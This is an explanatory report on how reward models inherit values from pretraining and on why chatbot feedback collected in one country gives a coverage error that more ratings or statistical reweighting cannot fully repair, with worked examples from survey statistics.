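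Ryan and colleagues also found a reward model whose bias did not carry over to the chatbot trained with it. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as "Which country has the best flag?", filled in 181 countries as answers, and scored them with the reward model used to train the chatbot Starling. The reward model's ranking of countries closely followed how favorably Americans had rated them in Gallup polls, with a correlation of 0.93 for the 2017 poll and 0.85 for 2023. But Starling's own ranking had little in common with the reward model's and closely resembled that of the Mistral model it was built on. Ryan and colleagues suggest that questions about countries hardly came up in training, so the reward model had little effect on those answers. By the same reasoning, feedback from one country would mostly affect a model's answers on the subjects that people in that country ask about.

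Later work, including that of Bhatia and colleagues, mostly supports the view that preference training changes a model's values less than earlier training stages do. Different training algorithms also produced different values from the same artificial preference data.

### Values that come from pretraining

A reward model is not neutral even before it learns from feedback, because developers usually build it from a language model that has already had pretraining, the initial training on text. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested how much of the language model's influence remains in the finished reward model. They examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma.

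Christian and colleagues gave reward models a question with a one-word answer, such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and had each model score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. In one comparison, the top answer was a form of "Freedom" for a reward model built on Llama and "Love" for one built on Gemma, even though the same developer had trained both on the same preferences. They then used 54 versions of the question, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst. When the question asked for the best thing, the models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma gave relatively high scores to words about relationships, such as "friends". The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. The same difference appeared in the Llama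 and Gemma language models before any preference training.

To test whether feedback could remove this difference, Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models, one built on Llama and one on Gemma, with identical data and settings. The difference shrank as they added data, but it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs to mostly disappear. The Stanford experiment used 600 pairs per country, less than 1% of that number. Alibaba's Qwen, a third model family, leaned toward relationships even more than Gemma, and 100,000 pairs did not close its gap with Llama or Gemma. One type of reward model still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though it was designed to preserve parts of the original model.

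These experiments measured achievement and relationships, and did not directly compare countries. Meta and Google are both American companies, so the gap between their models does not reflect a difference between countries. Still, the results show that two developers could collect the same feedback from the same people and end up with reward models with different values.

Other research suggests the same. In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used a psychological model of polite speech to track how language models balance competing goals during training. The largest shifts came early, and the choice of base model and pretraining data had more lasting effects than the choice of feedback data or training method. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle found that reward models poorly matched the opinions of several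 demographic groups. The work of Christian and colleagues suggests that raters may not be the only cause of such a mismatch.

### Telling a biased base model from biased feedback

A biased starting point and biased feedback can produce exactly the same finished model. Christian and colleagues give the standard formula for the result that reward training aims at:

P_tuned(y) = P_base(y) × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

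P_base(y) is the probability that the base model gives response y, and r(y) is its reward score. β sets how strongly training follows the reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the feedback, rather than replacing them.

In the earlier example, a user's parents object to a job abroad, and response A advises deciding alone while response B advises continuing to talk. Suppose one company starts from a base model that gives A and B equally often and trains it on the home-country ratings, which put A ahead by 1. With β at 1, the finished model gives A 73% of the time. A second company trains on ratings from all hundred countries, which put A behind by 0.4, but its base model gives A 80% of the time. Training lowers the odds of A from 4 to about 2.7, so this model also gives A 73% of the time.

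Both finished models give A 73% of the time, so surveying them would not reveal a difference. Surveying the base models would show that training raised the share from 50% at the first company and lowered it from 80% at the second. Ratings from more countries would help the first company. The second already has them and needs stronger training or a different base model. With stronger training (β at 5), the second company's model would give A only 35% of the time, and the first company's 99%.

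This example assumes that both reward models learned the ratings perfectly. In practice, the second company's reward model might inherit some of the base model's preference for A, which would further reduce the effect of the company's worldwide ratings.

An American-sounding chatbot is weak evidence that its raters were American, because at the scales tested so far, the base model and the example responses have usually shaped a model's values more than the preference data. But those tests used fairly small models and public datasets, and none used a large, value-laden set of ratings from a single country.

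A stronger experiment would train several copies of one base model, each on many thousands of value-laden ratings from a different country. It would survey the base model first, to measure any change from training. It would also train two copies on random halves of one country's ratings, to measure how much copies differ by chance.

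## How large is the error, and why does more data from the same country not shrink it?

Coverage error equals the uncovered share of the target population multiplied by the difference between the average answers of covered and uncovered people. More ratings from the same country change neither number, so they don't shrink the error. If feedback came only from Americans, the error could exceed 45 percentage points on a divisive moral question but would be close to zero on a question that people everywhere answer alike.

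### The coverage error formula

Suppose a company wants the average answer of its whole target population but hears only from the covered part. Call the uncovered share of the population u, the covered people's average Y_c and the uncovered people's average Y_u. The true average is

Y = (1 − u) × Y_c + u × Y_u

The company's data give Y_c instead. Subtracting the true average from it leaves

coverage error = Y_c − Y = u × (Y_c − Y_u)

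In the example of the job abroad, 73% of home-country users and 40% of all users prefer response A. If a tenth of all users live in the home country, then 36.3% of users elsewhere prefer A. The error is 0.9 × (73 − 36.3), or 33 points, as before.

If 5% of the population is missing, the error can't exceed 5 percentage points, however strongly the missing people disagree with everyone else. For a company with feedback from one country, this limit is usually too high to be useful, because most of its target population is missing.

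The World Values Survey gives a rough idea of how much opinion actually differs between countries. Respondents rated homosexuality from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), and Our World in Data's *Share of people who think homosexuality is never or rarely justified* (2025) groups answers from 1 to 4. In the 2017 US survey, about 26% of those who answered (657 of 2,552) chose 1 to 4, according to the unweighted counts in IHSN's catalog entry for the data, *World Values Survey* (2024). The other percentages below come from Our World in Data's *Hostility toward homosexuality remains common in many of the world's largest countries* and reflect surveys between 2017 and 2022. The population figures are rough.

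| Country | Never or rarely justified | Adults (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 26% | 260 |
| India | 65% | 1,000 |
| Russia | 75% | 115 |
| China | 83% | 1,100 |
| Pakistan | 91% | 140 |
| Indonesia | 93% | 200 |

If the target population is all adults in these six countries and only Americans supply feedback, the uncovered share is 2,555 / 2,815, or 0.908. Disapproval among the uncovered people averages 76.8%. The error is 0.908 × (26 − 76.8), or −46 percentage points, so the American data would show 26% disapproval when the true figure is 72%.

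That is the error in measuring an opinion, and the error in preference data could be quite different. For example, someone who disapproves of homosexuality may still prefer a chatbot that discusses it politely.

Survey respondents also rate how important family is in their lives. In almost every country, more than nine in ten people call it very or rather important. If 98% of Americans and 96% of everyone else gave one of those answers, the error would be 0.908 × 2, or about 1.8 points, even though the same people are missing.

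### Why more ratings don't help

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, splits the error of a data set's average into three factors:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the target population that appears in the data. To derive the formula, let R be 1 for each person in the data and 0 for everyone else, and let G be 1 for each person who prefers A and 0 for each who prefers B. The average of G in the data minus its average in the population equals the covariance of R and G divided by f. That covariance is the correlation between R and G, written ρ, times their standard deviations, √(f(1 − f)) and σ. Dividing by f gives the formula, which is exact if the recorded answers are true.

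Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation and uses it to measure data quality. It is zero if people who prefer A and people who prefer B are equally likely to appear in the data. The middle factor measures data quantity. It depends on the fraction of the population in the data rather than the number of people, and is zero only when the data include everyone. The standard deviation σ measures how much people's answers vary. If everyone agreed, σ would be zero and a single rating would be enough.

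Now suppose the chatbot has 100 million users, 10 million of them in the home country. The company picks home-country users at random and collects one rating from each. The margin of error below is the usual 95% figure, which the company would calculate from its own ratings.

| Home-country ratings | Quality (ρ) | Quantity, √((1 − f)/f) | Variability (σ) | Error | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
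| 10,000 | 0.00674 | 100 | 0.49 | 33 points | ±0.87 points |
| 1 million | 0.0677 | 9.95 | 0.49 | 33 points | ±0.09 points |
| 10 million | 0.2245 | 3 | 0.49 | 33 points | ±0.03 points |

Increasing the number of ratings from 10,000 to 10 million cuts the quantity factor from 100 to 3. But ρ rises by the same factor, because every new rating comes from the country where people like A more. The error is still 33 points in the last row, where the company has ratings from every user it can reach.

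Meng compares data sets of different quality by calculating how large a random sample would be equally accurate. That size is roughly σ² divided by the squared error, which here is 0.24 / 0.33², or about 2. An estimate of worldwide preference from ten million home-country ratings is therefore about as accurate as one from two users picked at random from all hundred countries combined.

Much smaller correlations can also greatly reduce accuracy. Using a survey from the 2016 US election, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and supporting Donald Trump. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, are as accurate as a random sample of about 400. If the correlation stays fixed as the data grow, as it does in Meng's analysis, a larger sample reduces the error, but the error starts much higher than sampling error, and the margin of error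 doesn't include this difference. In what Meng calls the Big Data Paradox, more data make people more confident in a misleading estimate.

*The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports the same pattern in a large survey of the 2024 election. The errors for Trump were within the normal range in states with small samples, such as Vermont and Wyoming, but reached more than ten standard deviations in the states with the largest samples, such as California and Texas.

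A company can't estimate ρ from its own ratings alone, because everyone in the data has R = 1 and there is nobody with R = 0 to compare them with. Pollsters learn their error when officials count the votes. There is no such count for a chatbot's advice about family duty, so the company would have to ask people in the missing countries.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

COVID-19 vaccination gave researchers a rare chance to check large surveys against an official count. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with records of first doses from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The largest survey, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi Group with Facebook, collected about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse collected about 75,000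 per round, and a poll by Axios and Ipsos about 1,000.

The largest survey, run through Facebook, had the largest error. By late May it put vaccine uptake at 70%, while the CDC's figure was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox, Harvard researchers say* (2021). Household Pulse overestimated uptake by 14 points and Axios–Ipsos by 4.2. The CDC's records were imperfect too, but even if they were off by 5%, the Facebook survey's error would still be at least 14 points. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April the Facebook survey's 250,000 weekly responses gave an estimate no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than 10 people would.

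Both big surveys had coverage gaps. The Facebook survey recruited only active Facebook users, and Household Pulse could contact only the roughly 81% of households for which the Census Bureau had a cell phone number or email address. But the formula shows that coverage can hardly have caused all of Household Pulse's error. Even if nobody in the other 19% of households had received a vaccine, leaving them out would have raised the estimate by only about 12 percentage points. A more realistic difference in vaccination rates would have raised it by much less, so nonresponse probably caused most of the error.

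Axios–Ipsos recruited people by mail and gave a tablet and internet access to those who were offline, a group the other surveys largely missed. One March round included 21 of them. When Bradley and colleagues removed these 21 people, the estimate rose by half a point, further from the truth.

Small samples can also be inaccurate. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two of them also missed the CDC figure. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 surveys in Germany with vaccination records and found significant errors in 29, with a median error of 9.8 points. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found that a survey in India with about 25,000 responses a week was off by 37 points on average, while one with about 2,700 was off by 14.

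The Facebook survey's researchers replied in *Big data, big problems* (2021) that Bradley and colleagues had judged it by the wrong standard. They meant the survey for purposes such as tracking trends, and they argue that the data defect correlation is little help in judging whether a survey suits those purposes. A survey with a constant bias could track change well, but here the bias grew, and both big surveys exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. The objection is stronger when a chatbot company only wants to know whether home-country users like this month's model better than last month's.

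### Variation between countries and within them

Most disagreement about values is between people who live in the same country. *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology* (Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues, 2020) defines the cultural distance between two countries as the share of the total variation in answers that lies between them. The distance is 0 when the two countries give the same mix of answers, and 1 when everyone within each country agrees but the two countries disagree completely. The paper uses World Values Survey answers from 170,247 people in 80 countries.

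The distance from the United States is 0.026 to Canada, 0.046 to Great Britain, 0.072 to Brazil, 0.093 to India, 0.115 to Japan, 0.150 to China and 0.178 to Indonesia. Egypt is the most distant country, at 0.234. So even between the United States and Egypt, more than three-quarters of the variation is within the two countries.

That may sound as if a missing country matters little, but a small share of variation can go with a large difference in opinion. For a yes/no question and two countries that count equally, the share is

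between-country share = (d/2)² / (p(1 − p))

where d is the difference between the countries' percentages and p is their average. If one-third of people say yes in one country and two-thirds in the other, d is 0.33 and p is 0.5. The share is only 0.11, although the two majorities are on opposite sides.

The table applies this formula to single questions. It also gives the coverage error if only the first country supplies feedback and the two countries count equally. The question about democracy and the economy is the GlobalOpinionQA question discussed earlier. The obedience figures show the percentage of people who call obedience an important quality in children, and come from *Worldwide divergence of values* (Jackson and Medvedev, 2024).

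| Question | Countries | Answers | Variation between countries | Coverage error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homosexuality never or rarely justified | US, Indonesia | 26%, 93% | 47% | −33.5 points |
| Homosexuality never or rarely justified | US, India | 26%, 65% | 15% | −19.5 points |
| Strong economy over good democracy | US, Russia | 41%, 83% | 19% | −21 points |
| Strong economy over good democracy | US, Turkey | 41%, 49% | 0.6% | −4 points |
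| Obedience in children, latest survey | Australia, Pakistan | 18%, 49% | 11% | −15.5 points |
| Obedience in children, first survey | Australia, Pakistan | 39%, 32% | 0.5% | +3.5 points |

The last two rows show that the error can grow over time. When the survey first reached Australia and Pakistan, Australians were slightly more likely than Pakistanis to value obedience. Jackson and Medvedev tracked 40 questions across 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that countries had moved apart on 27 of them. The spread of country averages grew by 141% for the question on homosexuality, 94% for prostitution, 61% for euthanasia and 42% for children's obedience. Most of this growth came from a widening gap between rich Western countries and the rest of the world on personal freedom, though the gap leveled off in the later surveys. A company that hears only from Americans is therefore likely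 to do worst on questions of personal freedom.

The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018, also found agreement on some points and disagreement on others. Millions of people played an online game in which they decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Players around the world tended to save humans over animals and larger groups over smaller ones. Players in a cluster of mostly Asian countries had a much weaker preference for saving the young over the old than players in a largely Latin American cluster. The players were volunteers, many of them young men, so their choices are a poor guide to what whole populations think.

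Collecting feedback from more places within the United States would add little. Muthukrishna and colleagues calculated the average cultural distance between regions as 0.01 within the United States, 0.05 within China, 0.09 within the European Union and 0.11 within India. Indian regions differ from one another slightly more than India as a whole differs from the United States, so in a country like India, ratings from one city could also leave a coverage error.

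### Choosing the target population

The next table shows how much the choice of target changes the error. It uses the same question about homosexuality and the same six countries as before, with feedback from Americans only. The mix of current users is invented, with 40% in the United States, 30% in India, 10% each in Indonesia and Russia, and 5% each in Pakistan and China.

| Target population | US share of the target | Never or rarely justified | Coverage error |
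| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current users | 40% | 55% | −29 points |
| All adults | 9% | 72% | −46 points |
| All six countries, counted equally | 17% | 72% | −46 points |

The last two errors match by coincidence. Without China, the error would be −39 points for all adults and −44 for countries counted equally.

The 29-point figure for current users assumes that each country's users think like its other adults, which is probably wrong. *Higher education predicts global cultural similarity to WEIRD countries* compared people in 95 countries and found that those with more education were culturally closer to Western countries. If chatbot users are better educated than average, the true error would be smaller.

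Each choice of target population has a drawback. If the company targets current users, its past decisions about where to launch determine whose values count. If it targets all adults, India and China make up three-quarters of the total. If it counts countries equally, an adult in Russia gets almost nine times the weight of one in India.

### When representative feedback matters

Statistics can't settle which target is right, because the answer depends on why the company asks people for their judgments at all. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three possible reasons. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the kind of training with a reward model described earlier.)

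Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to consider. Coyne's main example is OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose designers wrote that they were "aligning to our preferences" and favored annotators who agreed with them. The target population is then a handful of people at the company. Annotators don't need to be representative, and they can come from any country if they can predict what the designers would say.

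Under the evidence model, annotators help the company find something out. To check whether a medication dose is correct, the company needs people who know about medicine, wherever they live. To learn whether a joke is offensive to a community, it needs a representative sample of that community, or people who know its standards well. Coyne adds that often only the people whom a response would hurt can foresee the harm, so the company needs a wide range of people even if there is a fact to discover.

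Under the authority model, annotators have some right to decide how the system behaves because they represent the public. Coyne compares them to a "mini-legislature." They have this right only if the company selects them randomly or representatively and agrees to be bound by their decisions.

Coyne recommends choosing a model for each kind of judgment: extension for style, evidence for facts and offensiveness, and authority for political controversies. Coyne writes about annotators, but the distinction also applies to deployment feedback. A company that wants a cheerful tone can use home-country ratings or no ratings at all. The same ratings are poor evidence of what offends people in Indonesia. They carry no authority on political questions, even in the home country, because the users who press a thumbs button are not a random sample of any population.

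The job abroad is a harder case because reasonable people will go on disagreeing about how much weight to give parents' wishes. For such questions, Coyne accepts either extension or authority, so the company could openly apply its own view or ask a representative group to decide. The 33-point error is irrelevant to the first option but matters a great deal for the second. The company couldn't fairly present the home country's ratings as the wishes of its users worldwide. The authority model also doesn't determine which public should decide, so the company would still have to choose between users, adults and countries.

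### One average for countries that disagree

Even without coverage error, a company could train a model that suits no country. Suppose the hundred countries have equal numbers of users. In half of them 80% of users prefer A, and in the other half 20% do. With ratings from every user, the company would correctly find that 50% prefer A. The Bradley-Terry formula would then give A and B the same score, and a base model that initially gave each response half the time would continue to do so. In every country, half the answers would be the one most users there like less. If the model gave each country its majority's choice, 80% of users would get the response they prefer instead of 50%.

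The survey data contain real cases of this kind. The average of the American and Indonesian figures on homosexuality is 59.5%, more than 33 points from either country's figure. Sweden and Colombia are at similar cultural distances from the United States (0.115 and 0.102) but are 0.261 from each other. A model midway between Sweden and Colombia could fit both poorly.

When one group is much larger than the other, the smaller one has little influence on the average. Coyne uses the term "majoritarian collapse" for the failure to consider a minority's preferences when ethics requires it, and suggests that weighting by group may help. Weighting changes how much each group influences the average, but the model still follows a single average.

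The alternative is to treat each country as a separate target and let the model answer differently in each. For Indonesia, the uncovered share is then 100%, so American feedback on the homosexuality question would be off by the full difference of 67 points. Russian feedback would be off by 18 points and Pakistani feedback by only 2. But the company would need answers from Indonesians to know that Pakistan was the best substitute.

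## When can reweighting repair a coverage gap in principle?

Reweighting can remove coverage error completely if every group in the target population appears in the data and, within each group, the missing people answer on average like the people who are present. When a whole country is missing, these two conditions are hard to meet together. If the company treats country as a grouping trait, the missing country's groups are empty. If it leaves country out, it has to assume, for example, that Indonesians answer on average like Americans of the same age, education and other grouping traits.

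### The post-stratified estimate

Suppose the company sorts people into groups, such as young and old. Let P_g be group g's share of the target population and p_g its share of the data. Let Y_g be the group's true average answer and y_g its average in the data. Then

true average = Σ P_g × Y_g

average in the data = Σ p_g × y_g

Post-stratification gives every record in group g the weight P_g / p_g. The weighted average is

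Σ p_g × (P_g / p_g) × y_g = Σ P_g × y_g

The data's own shares cancel, and the population's shares take their place. Subtracting the true average leaves

remaining error = Σ P_g × (y_g − Y_g)

The weights exist only if p_g is above zero for every group in the target population. This condition is *overlap*. The remaining error is zero if y_g equals Y_g in every group, which is *conditional similarity*: within a group, people in the data and people missing from it answer alike on average. (Errors in different groups could also cancel by luck.)

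Sarig and colleagues use the standard statistical names, "positivity" for overlap and "missing at random" for conditional similarity. Researchers need much the same conditions to estimate a treatment's effect without a randomized trial. In *Theory and practice in non-probability surveys*, Mercer, Kreuter and colleagues (2017) use that parallel to work out when a survey without a random sample can avoid selection bias. In *Improving multilevel regression and poststratification with structured priors*, Gao, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) caution that post-stratification requires both accurate population shares and a sample that is representative within each group.

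### When weighting makes the error larger

In an invented example, the covered country's data contain equal numbers of young and old people. 80% of the young and 50% of the old approve of a certain response, so average approval is 65%. The company wants the average for the missing countries, where 75% of people are young. It gives young people a weight of 0.75 / 0.5, or 1.5, and old people a weight of 0.25 / 0.5, or 0.5. The weighted average is 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 50, or 72.5%.

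Whether 72.5% is right depends on what people abroad think, as the table shows for three possible cases.

| Approval abroad (young, old) | True average abroad | Error without weighting | Error with weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80%, 50% | 72.5% | −7.5 points | 0 |
| 90%, 70% | 85% | −20 points | −12.5 points |
| 40%, 20% | 35% | +30 points | +37.5 points |

If people abroad answer like people of the same age at home, weighting gives the exact answer. If they instead approve at 40% and 20%, weighting raises the error from 30 points to 37.5. The missing countries are younger, which alone would make the home figure 7.5 points too low. But people abroad also approve less at every age, which alone would make it 37.5 points too high. Without weights, these errors partly cancel. Weighting corrects only the error from age mix, so the full 37.5-point error remains.

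Weighting by age reduces the error if both differences point the same way, as in the middle row, or if the age difference is more than twice as large as the other. The company can't tell from home ratings which case it is in.

A post-stratified estimate also can't fall outside the range of the group averages in the data. Any weighting by age in this example gives a figure between 50% and 80%, so none could reach 35%. To get Indonesia's 93% disapproval of homosexuality from American answers, the company would have to find at least one group of Americans in which 93% or more disapprove, and give such groups nearly all the weight.

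### Country as a grouping trait

The company could try to avoid the assumption by grouping people by country as well as age. Young Indonesians would then be a separate group that makes up part of the target population but none of the data. Their weight would be P_g / 0, which is undefined.

Some coverage gaps are less severe. Chen, Li and Wu (2023), in *Dealing with undercoverage for non-probability survey samples*, distinguish between gaps that arise by chance and gaps that exclude a certain kind of person. If researchers recruit shoppers at local malls, most residents are absent that day, but ordinary weighting methods can work because nearly everyone in the target population might have come. A survey that requires internet access gives people without it no chance of being included. A launch in one country likewise excludes everyone elsewhere.

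Leaving country out of the grouping avoids creating groups with no respondents for the missing countries. The overlap condition in a presentation published by NISS (2017), an American statistics institute, allows this because it requires only that no kind of person with distinct answers be systematically missing. All Indonesians could be missing without harm if they would answer like people in the data who share their measured traits.

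But then reweighting depends entirely on conditional similarity, and we can't test that with the home ratings. They would be the same whether 80% or 40% of young Indonesians approved. *Statistical inference with non-probability survey samples* notes that, in general, nobody can test this condition from the sample alone.

### Raking

To post-stratify on several traits, the company needs to know how many people have each combination of traits. Often it knows only the separate totals, such as how many people are old and how many have no degree. *Raking* uses these totals. The analyst weights the data to match the age totals, then the education totals. The second adjustment disturbs the age mix, so the analyst repeats both until the weighted data match both sets of totals.

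In the next example, 60% of the population is young and 60% has a degree. The data include no old people without degrees.

| Group | Share of population | Share of data | Share after raking | Approval in the data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Young, degree | 35% | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| Young, no degree | 25% | 20% | 40% | 70% |
| Old, degree | 25% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Old, no degree | 15% | 0% | 0% | unknown |

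After raking, the data match the population on age and on education, but they still contain no old people without degrees. The estimate is 0.2 × 80 + 0.4 × 70 + 0.4 × 60, or 68%. It is correct only if the missing group approves at 50%, which means that lacking a degree lowers approval by 10 points among the old, as it does among the young. If the missing group's approval is really 30%, the true average is 65% and the raked estimate is 3 points too high.

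Raking can correct for an empty combination of traits if the traits' effects simply add up, but not for a trait value that no one in the data has. If country is one of the traits, Indonesia's total stays zero whatever the analyst multiplies it by.

### Propensity weighting

In *propensity weighting*, the analyst combines the company's data with a reference sample of the target population and fits a model that uses a person's traits to predict the probability, p, that they belong to the company's data. People with a low p get a large weight. In the software by Sarig and colleagues, the weight is (1 − p) / p, so a p of 0.5 gives a weight of 1 and a p of 0.1 gives a weight of 9. The method can handle many traits at once, including ones like exact age that don't divide naturally into groups.

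The usual model for p is a logistic regression, which always gives a chance above zero. Chen and colleagues call this model "clearly misspecified" when some people have no chance of inclusion. If the company leaves country out of the model, the software will still produce weights. Home users who resemble Indonesians in age and education will get large weights, and the output will not show that Indonesians supplied no data.

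One response to a coverage gap is to estimate a different quantity. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *A tutorial for propensity score weighting methods* that without overlap, the usual average treatment effects can become impossible to determine from the data, and they offer guidance on which quantity to estimate. For a chatbot company, that could mean reporting only on the kinds of people it has data from, which would be honest but would not repair the gap.

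### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

*Multilevel regression with post-stratification* (MRP) produces an estimate even for an empty group. The analyst fits a regression that predicts answers from people's traits, then uses the prediction for each group in place of y_g in the post-stratification formula. Like post-stratification, MRP needs the population share of every combination of traits, and *Bounding MrP* (2026) points out that census data may give only separate totals for each trait.

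The regression is "multilevel" because it treats groups such as states as varying around a common pattern. Through partial pooling, a state with thousands of respondents gets an estimate close to its own average, while a state with a handful gets one closer to the value that the common pattern predicts. For a state with no respondents, the estimate is the predicted value. *Unit Level Modeling of Survey Data for Small Area Estimation* (2019) lists the ability to produce such estimates among the method's advantages. *On the Use of Auxiliary Variables in Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (2020) reports that analysts usually predict answers for all groups in the population, including those with no respondents.

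This can work for American states because national surveys reach many of them. Gao and colleagues, for example, include each state's past vote and share of religious conservatives in one model. With answers from many states, the analyst can measure how much of the difference between states those facts explain and how much remains. The remaining difference indicates how far off the prediction for an unsurveyed state might be.

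With data from one country, the analyst can measure neither. A simple model for countries would be

log odds of approval = b + a_age + c_country, where c_country ~ Normal(0, σ²)

The log odds are ln(p / (1 − p)) for an approval rate p. The common starting level is b, a_age is the effect of age, and c_country is how far a country departs from the common pattern. The standard deviation σ measures how much countries typically differ. Home ratings show the sum of b and the home country's c, but not how much each contributes. They also contain no information about σ, because they come from only one country.

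The analyst therefore has to choose σ. Young people at home approve at 80%, which gives log odds of ln(80/20), or 1.39. If the analyst sets σ at 0.5 and has no prior view of b, the 95% range for young people in a missing country runs from 50% to 94%. If σ is 1, it runs from 20% to 98%. The best estimate is 80% either way, because the model only has data from the home country. In the earlier case where 40% of young people abroad approve, only the wider range would contain the true value.

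Gao and colleagues show how an analyst can build in more detailed assumptions. Their models pull estimates for each age group toward those for neighboring age groups, since people of similar ages probably have similar opinions. An analyst could also pull estimates for Canada toward those for the United States. But with only American data, the analyst would again have to choose the strength of that pull rather than estimate it.

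### A simulation with part of the population excluded

Chen and colleagues used a simulation to test several of these methods when some people have no chance of inclusion. They generated a population of 20,000 people with three traits and excluded up to 40% of them, choosing those whose traits gave them the least access to the survey. They then drew about 1,000 people from the rest. They also drew a separate random sample of 500 people from the whole population, for whom they used data on traits but not answers.

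The prediction models assumed a straight-line relation between traits and answers. This was correct in some runs, but in others one trait also had a curved effect. The table gives the average error as a percentage of the true value. "Prediction" means fitting a regression to the 1,000 people and using it to predict answers for the random sample.

| Share excluded | True relation | No correction | Propensity weighting | Prediction |
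| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | Straight line | 17.2% | −0.1% | 0.0% |
| 40% | Straight line | 21.8% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 0% | Curved | 16.5% | −0.2% | 6.5% |
| 40% | Curved | 35.7% | 8.7% | 10.6% |

Propensity weighting was accurate for both linear and curved relations when everyone could take part, but only for linear ones when 40% of people were excluded. Even in the worst case, it removed about three-quarters of the error.

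However, the excluded people's answers followed the same rule as everyone else's, so people with the same traits answered alike on average. The simulation tests what happens when overlap fails but conditional similarity holds. For a missing country, conditional similarity is the more doubtful assumption. Reweighting real surveys has had mixed results even within one country. *Statistical Estimation Methods in Volunteer Panel Web Surveys* (Lee, 2004) found that propensity weighting combined with population totals reduced bias but did not remove it.

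### Which traits would have to explain the difference?

Whether weighting can work for a missing country depends on why that country's answers differ. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study this as a problem of *transportability*, meaning whether researchers can carry a result from one population to another. In their main example, a trial in Los Angeles measures a treatment's effect in each age group, and the researchers want to know its effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, then

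effect in New York = Σ (effect at age z in Los Angeles) × (share of New Yorkers aged z)

This is post-stratification applied to effects instead of answers. Pearl and Bareinboim trace the calculation to a century-old tradition in demography, but they ask what would justify assuming that the effect at each age is the same across populations.

To answer this, researchers draw a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. They add a marker pointing at each variable that might work differently in the two populations. The New York formula is valid if a marker points at age and none points at the outcome. If markers point at every variable, the populations share nothing that would let researchers carry a result from one to the other.

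In the example of the job abroad, users in different countries may differ in age, education and whether their parents have pensions, all of which could affect whether they prefer A. Weighting can correct for these differences if the company measures the traits. But if two users who match on every measured trait still disagree because they grew up in different countries, the diagram needs a marker pointing at the preference, and weighting would not remove that part of the difference.

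Measuring a trait that only correlates with the real cause is also not enough. Pearl and Bareinboim use language skill as an example. If skill is only a stand-in for age, people with the same skill in two cities may differ greatly in age, and so may respond differently to the treatment.

The same thing could happen with education. Suppose that in every country 85% of users whose parents have a pension prefer A, compared with 25% of users whose parents don't have one. Nothing else affects the choice. The company records users' education but not whether their parents have a pension.

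| | Home country | Missing country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Users with a degree | 50% | 20% |
| Parents have a pension, among users with a degree | 90% | 40% |
| Parents have a pension, among users without a degree | 70% | 15% |
| Prefer A, among users with a degree | 79% | 49% |
| Prefer A, among users without a degree | 67% | 34% |
| Prefer A, all users | 73% | 37% |

Weighting the home ratings by education gives 0.2 × 79 + 0.8 × 67, or 69.4%, which removes only 3.6 points of a 36-point error. A fifth of users in the missing country have parents with a pension, so weighting by pensions would give 0.2 × 85 + 0.8 × 25, or exactly 37%.

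The company would therefore have to identify the traits that cause the disagreement, record them for its home users and find out how common they are in the missing country. Age and education are relatively easy to get. Religious belief or parents' reliance on their children might matter more for a question about family duty, and a chatbot company is unlikely to know either.

Some causes are also nearly the same for everyone in a country, such as its laws or what its schools teach. If the home country gives every retired person a pension, no home user has a retired parent without one. Overlap fails again, and we can't learn from home ratings what difference a pension makes.

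### The price of extreme weights

Even when both conditions hold, weighting makes an estimate less precise, because a few people may end up counting for a great many others. The usual measure of this loss is Kish's *effective sample size*, named after the statistician Leslie Kish, which Sarig and colleagues give as

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

Here w is each record's weight. The result is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise average. In the example with young and old people, where the weights are 1.5 and 0.5, the result for 10,000 records is 8,000.

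The loss grows quickly when a group is rare in the data. Suppose the company has 10,000 ratings and one group makes up half the target population. The table shows what happens as that group's share of the data falls. The margins of error are for an average near 50%.

| Group's share of the data | Ratings from the group | Weight of each | Effective sample size | Margin of error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
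| 50% | 5,000 | 1 | 10,000 | ±1.0 points |
| 10% | 1,000 | 5 | 3,600 | ±1.6 points |
| 1% | 100 | 50 | 396 | ±4.9 points |
| 0.1% | 10 | 500 | 40 | ±15.5 points |
| 0% | 0 | undefined | none | none |

With 100 ratings from the group, the company has collected 10,000 ratings in total, but its weighted estimate is only as precise as one from 396 ratings. That loss of precision could still be worthwhile if weighting removes a 33-point coverage error. With only 10 ratings from the group, the answers of a few unusual people could change the result.

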